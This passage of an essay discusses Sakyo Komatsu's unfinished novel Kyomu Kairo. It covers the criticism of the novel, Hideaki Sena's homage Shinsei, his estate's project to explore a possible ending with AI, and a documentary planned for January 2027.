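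Miyazaki built the text around four works: "Pacem in Terris", *Japan Sinks*, "The Gordian Knot" and *Kyomu Kairō*. He chose the unfinished *Kyomu Kairō* over *At the End of an Endless Stream*, which regularly comes first when Japanese readers vote for the best science fiction, as Tatsumi mentions in his introduction to the 2002 interview. Miyazaki added a chapter on *At the End of an Endless Stream* when he expanded the text into a book the following year.

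Miyazaki thinks mainstream novelists no longer state their philosophy directly, and that fiction setting out a whole view of the world has survived mostly in popular genres. One of his examples is Kiyoshi Kasai's *Bye-bye, Angel*, a detective novel that is also a reckoning with the United Red Army, a far-left group that killed a dozen of its own members in the winter of 1971–72. If he is right, it is reasonable to look for Komatsu's philosophy in his plots. Miyazaki finds in them "a grand system of thought" about the significance of the universe's existence and the meaning of human perception.

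Miyazaki complains that most critics who attempted this before him mistook the principles of Zoroastrianism for Komatsu's own. Zoroastrianism is an ancient Iranian religion that explains the world as a struggle between good and evil. In Miyazaki's view, Komatsu valued it as a "negative mediation", a philosophical term for a position that somebody works through and rejects on the way to their own. A reader who made the critics' mistake might expect *Kyomu Kairō* to end with HE2 taking sides in a cosmic war. Miyazaki would presumably expect the ending to depend on what HE2 comes to know, because on his reading it matters that the universe has somebody to perceive it. Such an ending wouldn't answer Sanemori Komatsu's question about fellow feeling, since HE2 could learn everything about SS without either feeling anything for the other.

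Miyazaki doesn't explain in the article how *Kyomu Kairō* fits the system, so this application of it is a guess. If a critic works out the novel's missing conclusion from Komatsu's other books, it will agree with those books even though Komatsu might have been about to change his mind, so it can't count as further evidence that he had one consistent philosophy.

The novelist Hideaki Sena wrote the commentary in the new paperback and has also responded with a work of fiction, *Shinsei* (新生). He has a doctorate in pharmacy and is best known for the horror novel *Parasite Eve*, but he has also written about machine minds, notably in *Descartes' Locked Room* (2005), which features a robot named Kenichi. In its announcement, Bunka Hōsō describes *Shinsei* as "homage-like" but doesn't say what Sena keeps of Komatsu's premise or what he changes. Even if HE2 and SS appear in it, what happens to them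 is Sena's invention and isn't evidence of what Komatsu planned.

*Shinsei* means "new life" or "rebirth", which would suit a story about a mind that outlives its maker. It is also the usual Japanese title of Dante's *Vita Nuova*, so Sena may have chosen the title partly as a tribute to Komatsu.

Scholars have written little about even Komatsu's most famous book, *Japan Sinks*, and an unfinished novel with a much smaller readership was unlikely to attract more attention. Yōko Araki (2024), in *クライ・ファイとして読む日本沈没シリーズ* ("Reading the *Japan Sinks* Series as Cli-Fi"), repeats a 2010 observation by Kōji Toba of Waseda University that scholars of Japanese literature have largely ignored *Japan Sinks* despite its enormous sales. Toba blamed Komatsu's reputation as a popular writer. Araki adds that people outside the field, including Tatsumi, who specialises in American literature, have taken more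 interest.

Xu's thesis, which concentrates on the period up to the mid-1970s, shows that much of the narration in *Japan Sinks* stays close to individual characters and what they can see, even though the novel gives the impression that somebody is looking down on the whole country. Most descriptions of *Kyomu Kairō* dwell on its size, but if Komatsu narrated it as he did *Japan Sinks*, readers should pay at least as much attention to what HE2 can and can't see.

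### The estate's AI project

The Komatsu Sakyō Library, which manages Komatsu's works and is headed by his son Sanemori, is using AI to investigate where the novel was going. According to VG+, the library has an AI analyse the works and papers Komatsu left, looks at the novel's world, characters and intellectual background, and explores how the story might be completed. The article doesn't name the AI model or describe the method further. The library also wants to see how an AI interprets an unfinished plan, and to use the experience to think about how people and AI should relate to each other.

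In "*Kyomu Kairō* Afterwards" (その後の『虚無回廊』), his contribution to the 2026 paperback, Sanemori Komatsu reports on the attempt to find an ending with AI. So far the attempt appears to have produced only this account, since VG+'s list of the book's contents includes no AI-written ending.

In the passage that VG+ quotes, he connects the novel directly with the present, writing that humanity needs AI's help with problems such as energy, extreme weather, war and pandemics, but that AI may itself threaten humanity. Conversation with an alien intelligence therefore seems to him the same problem that people now face with AI. The comparison is reasonable, but it is his own, made about forty years after his father started the book. It also fits the plot awkwardly, because the novel already has a machine mind, HE2, which is on the visitors' side of the conversation. An AI given instructions based on this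 reading might turn SS into a symbol of AI, which Komatsu may never have intended.

What such a project can reveal about Komatsu's intentions depends on what his papers contain. If they include a note about the ending, an AI could find it quickly among thousands of pages. The note itself would be the evidence, and anyone could check it. Charles Dickens left *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* unfinished, and the best evidence for his plan is what he told his friend John Forster. Komatsu's dialogue with Hori could be equally valuable if they discussed the ending.

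Without a note or a witness, an AI can only propose endings that fit what Komatsu published, and many would fit. In the 2002 interview, for example, he said that at university he went on from Dante's *Inferno* to *Purgatory* but found it hard to get as far as *Paradise*. Because *Kyomu Kairō* has three parts and no ending, an AI could easily propose that HE2 should finish by ascending through SS to a vision of light. That ending would be neat and sound like Komatsu, but he didn't connect Dante with the novel in that interview.

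The library could test its method by giving the AI most of a finished Komatsu story and asking it to write the rest. The story would have to be obscure, because a large language model's training data probably describes how *Japan Sinks* ends. The library could also ask for an ending to *Kyomu Kairō* without supplying the private papers. If the AI produced much the same ending as before, the papers would have contributed little, and the ending would reflect the model's habits more than Komatsu's.

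Even a method that passed these tests would show only that Komatsu's endings tend to follow from his beginnings, not that he had decided on this one. He may have had one ending in mind in 1987 and another in 2000, or he may have hoped to discover it as he wrote, in which case there is no intention to recover. An AI could still usefully list the questions the novel leaves open and catch contradictions, such as visitors who could not have arrived in time. A writer who wanted to finish the book would need that list, but would still have to invent the ending.

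### The documentary and the question of influence

Bunka Hōsō plans to broadcast its documentary on 3 January 2027, in an 85-minute slot. When the producers announced it on 15 October 2026, they had barely begun work and had not settled on a title. VG+ says the programme will use AI analysis to explore how the story might have continued, but the producers intend to search for the ending without supplying one. They hope to understand a little of how Komatsu thought. They expect Sena to talk about what the novel means to him, and Sanemori Komatsu to describe how his father worked on it and why it was the last thing he wrote. The son's memories could be the most valuable part, since he may know which of the "various reasons" mattered.

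Another planned guest is Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University. In 2023, he led a project that used AI to help create a new episode of Osamu Tezuka's manga *Black Jack*, more than thirty years after Tezuka's death. People chose among the AI's suggestions and turned them into a finished story. The producers invited Kurihara to discuss the benefits and dangers of AI, but they don't say the novel influenced his research.

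They and VG+ also don't name any other AI researcher, or writer on AI safety, who took an idea from *Kyomu Kairō*. The only successor Bunka Hōsō names for the novel is Sena's fiction. Komatsu did report a trace of readers for another of his novels, telling Napier and colleagues that he spotted *Day of Resurrection* in news footage of the compound of Aum Shinrikyō, the cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

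The novel is unlikely to have influenced English-language writing about AI safety, since it apparently hasn't been translated. Any influence is more likely to be found in Japan. Someone who read the first volume as a twenty-year-old student in 1987 would now be about fifty-nine, and may well have spent a career in computing. If the novel affected that career, they would most naturally mention it in an interview or memoir.
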